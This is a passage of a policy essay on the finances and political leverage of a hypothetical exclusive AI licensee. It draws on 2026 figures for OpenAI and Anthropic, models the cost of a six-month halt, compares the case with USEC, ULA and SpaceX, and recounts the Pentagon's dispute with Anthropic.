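USEC shows that a company can need subsidy without having a monopoly. Competition from other suppliers was one reason it failed. The government kept paying because it wanted an American technology that it could use for weapons. An AI licensee that lost its customers to foreign models might survive similarly, with its government as the main buyer.

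SpaceX is now the opposite case, since it does not need capability payments to survive but the government would have great difficulty replacing it. Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, calculate that it launched 94% of American payload mass in 2025. Demand for launches was thin, so SpaceX created its own, and 72% of its launches that year carried satellites for Starlink, its internet service.

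In June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that the government could not do without most of them.

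Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that governments also hesitate to restrain a dominant space company because doing so might help a foreign rival. A government would have the same reason to hesitate over an AI licensee in a race with China. A profitable licensee could pass the solvency test and still be too important for the government to punish.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so their finances are the best guide to those of an AI licensee. Their results for the third quarter of 2026 were very different.

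| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $17bn |
| Operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Compute spending, planned or committed | $856bn | Nearly $900bn |

According to press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and another $40 billion next year, although it also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. Its compute plan grew from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

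OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have been poor. Early in 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It later raised this to $17 billion, and then to $25 billion in early 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, 2026). A licensor that based a licence on such forecasts could face requests for far more money than it had planned to provide.

Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. It made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), before returning to a small loss. Its very large net losses come mainly from an accounting rule. Investors held notes they could exchange for shares, and as the company's value rose, Anthropic had to record the notes' increase in value as a loss.

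Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* describes a draft prospectus from September in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of this, or about $414 billion, was spending that the company either could not cancel or would owe whether or not it used the machines.

By the time Anthropic went public in November, the total had risen to nearly $900 billion, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). The 80% figure does not apply to the new total because the two sums cover different contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) also points out that a similar estimate of $807 billion mixed firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

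The yearly cost matters more for solvency. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. About $37 billion of that is for Nvidia chips rented from SpaceX's AI business, under a contract Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The other four contracts, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, total about $66 billion a year, and Anthropic can leave them only in narrow circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier.

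### The cost of a six-month halt

Suppose an exclusive licensee owed $103 billion a year for compute and had Anthropic's revenue at the end of October 2026, which was $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month. If monthly revenue rose by $0.75 billion each month, a little less than the increase Anthropic reported for October, the licensee would take in $131 billion over the next twelve months.

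Now suppose the licensor stops all new releases for the first six months. If existing customers stay but growth stops, revenue for the year falls to $92 billion. If customers also leave and monthly revenue drops by $0.3 billion each month until the halt ends, revenue for the year falls to $77 billion.

| | Revenue | Compute bill | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | $131bn | $103bn | +$28bn |
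| Six-month halt, revenue flat | $92bn | $103bn | −$11bn |
| Six-month halt, revenue falling | $77bn | $103bn | −$26bn |

The halt costs nearly $40 billion in the milder case and about $54 billion in the worse one. Salaries and other costs would make every row worse. But the full compute bill would not come due at once, because suppliers will deliver the machines over several years.

We can only guess how many customers would leave. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to customers' dislike of some of its models and the strength of a new one from OpenAI. Customers of an exclusive licensee would have no domestic competitor to switch to. But open-weight models are only about half a year behind the frontier, so during a six-month halt they could match most of what the licensee sold.

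The licensee might also earn more from its existing models. At least two-thirds of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and the company says customers want more than it can supply. If the licensor halted training as well as releases, the licensee could use some of the chips this freed to serve more customers. Supporters of a monopoly would prefer that it use them for safety research, which brings in no money.

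The licensee could also cancel contracts. If it gave notice on the $37 billion contract on the first day of the halt, it would save about $28 billion over the year, enough to cover the shortfall in either case. But it would lose more than a third of the compute it was paying for, and someone else could rent those chips before the halt ended.

A licensee could pay for a single halt from savings. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, as Mowshowitz notes, and raised more than $107 billion from share sales in November. OpenAI would be in a worse position, because it was trying to raise $20 billion in December to help cover losses it already expected, and a halt on this scale might have tripled what it needed. A licensor that wanted the option of ordering a halt could require the licensee to keep enough cash for six months of compute payments, about $52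 billion in this example.

An article in Common Dreams argues that contracts of this kind give Anthropic a strong reason to resist any pause. It proposes a federal licence for frontier developers, with a power to pause that no "take-or-pay" contract (one that charges the customer whether or not it uses the service) could override. The developer would then stop paying during a pause, and its suppliers would take the loss. Anthropic has warned investors that some of those suppliers depend on outside finance. The government might therefore have to rescue a data-centre company instead of the developer.

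A cheaper solution would be to put a pause clause in new contracts and let suppliers charge for it. If a supplier expected a 10% chance each year of losing six months' rent, it would need about 5% more rent to make up for the average loss. That would add about $5 billion a year to a bill of $103 billion, though lenders would probably demand more for the uncertainty. The clause would have to be in the contract before the supplier borrowed the money to build.

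### A training run costing a trillion dollars

Later contracts may be much larger than those of 2026. MacAskill says the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would be more than the cost of all the compute in OpenAI's July plan.

If the resulting model earned money for two years before something better replaced it, it would have to bring in $500 billion a year beyond the cost of serving customers to recover the trillion dollars. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026. At that margin, the licensee would need $588 billion a year in revenue, about seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. It would need less if much of the trillion dollars went on chips it could use again.

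Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a further sevenfold rise by 2030 is possible. But private investors would have to provide the money before knowing whether the revenue would come. Anthropic's share offering, the largest in history, raised $81 billion. A trillion dollars is roughly what the United States spends on defence in a year, and few lenders other than governments could risk that much. A licensor that wanted a run that expensive would therefore probably have to pay for part of it or guarantee the debt.

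Rescuing an AI licensee would also cost far more than supporting ULA or USEC. According to GAO, the Defense Department and NASA together committed over $48 billion to SpaceX and ULA for launches and related work from 2008. That would cover less than six months of the compute bill in the earlier example. Congress could afford to support a rocket company with little public attention, but it would have to debate a subsidy for an AI licensee openly. This might make the government more willing to let the licensee's investors lose their money.

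### State money so far

Government has paid for little of the AI industry's growth so far. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. She soon retracted this, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. But OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

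David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Friar by ruling out a federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. That reasoning would not apply if only one developer were licensed.

The administration has been more willing to support companies that supply AI developers. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive in grants. That November the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. Officials have since discussed taking stakes in AI companies, and Sanders's bill proposes a half-share. Neither would by itself make a licensee dependent, though a government that owned shares would lose money whenever it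 enforced a rule that was costly to the company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Military orders are a small part of AI companies' income. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling that summer. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at roughly $33 billion. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in those months, it would have provided only about 0.6% of that revenue.

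Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

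Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a judge in California ruled against the Pentagon under one of them, which requires an adversary to be involved. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a company could "manipulate" its product under that law by training a model to refuse certain tasks, even if it acted in good faith. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage, not to punish a company that was open about its safety restrictions (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

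Anthropic easily survived the ban financially, with revenue rising from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. This is good evidence that a developer with enough commercial customers can refuse a defence ministry. ULA could not have done so, because it had few other customers.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because it could buy from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Under an exclusive licence, excluding the licensee would mean giving up lawful access to frontier models, so the Pentagon would have more reason to negotiate. But the government would also control the licence and could make "all lawful use" a condition of renewal, so the licensee might have to accept the military's terms even if it earned almost nothing from military orders.

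Under a shared licence, several governments would have to agree to such a condition. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would include Germany and Japan as well as the United States. Germany and Japan might refuse, but the United States might be able to outvote them under his draft treaty.

### Whether commercial demand would be enough

Strong commercial demand is the best reason to expect an AI licensee to do better than ULA or USEC. The Air Force bought a few launches a year, and uranium enrichers sold to a limited number of power stations. By contrast, Anthropic had 11,900 customers in September 2026 that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, and these customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $50 billion by October, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

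A monopoly could improve these finances further, because the licensee could charge more and would not have to match a domestic rival's spending on research.

Demand for AI could still fall short of expectations. In the 1990s the Air Force also expected commercial customers to pay for its rockets, but the demand forecasts had proved wrong before the first rocket flew. AI companies already have the customers that the satellite companies only hoped for, but they have signed compute contracts sized for many more. If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $81 billion a year, it would not cover the $103 billion compute bill.

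The licence itself could reduce demand. If the licensor restricted the best models to approved customers, the licensee would lose some of the commercial revenue that makes AI different from rockets and uranium. Competition from open-weight models would make it hard to recover that revenue by charging more for older models.
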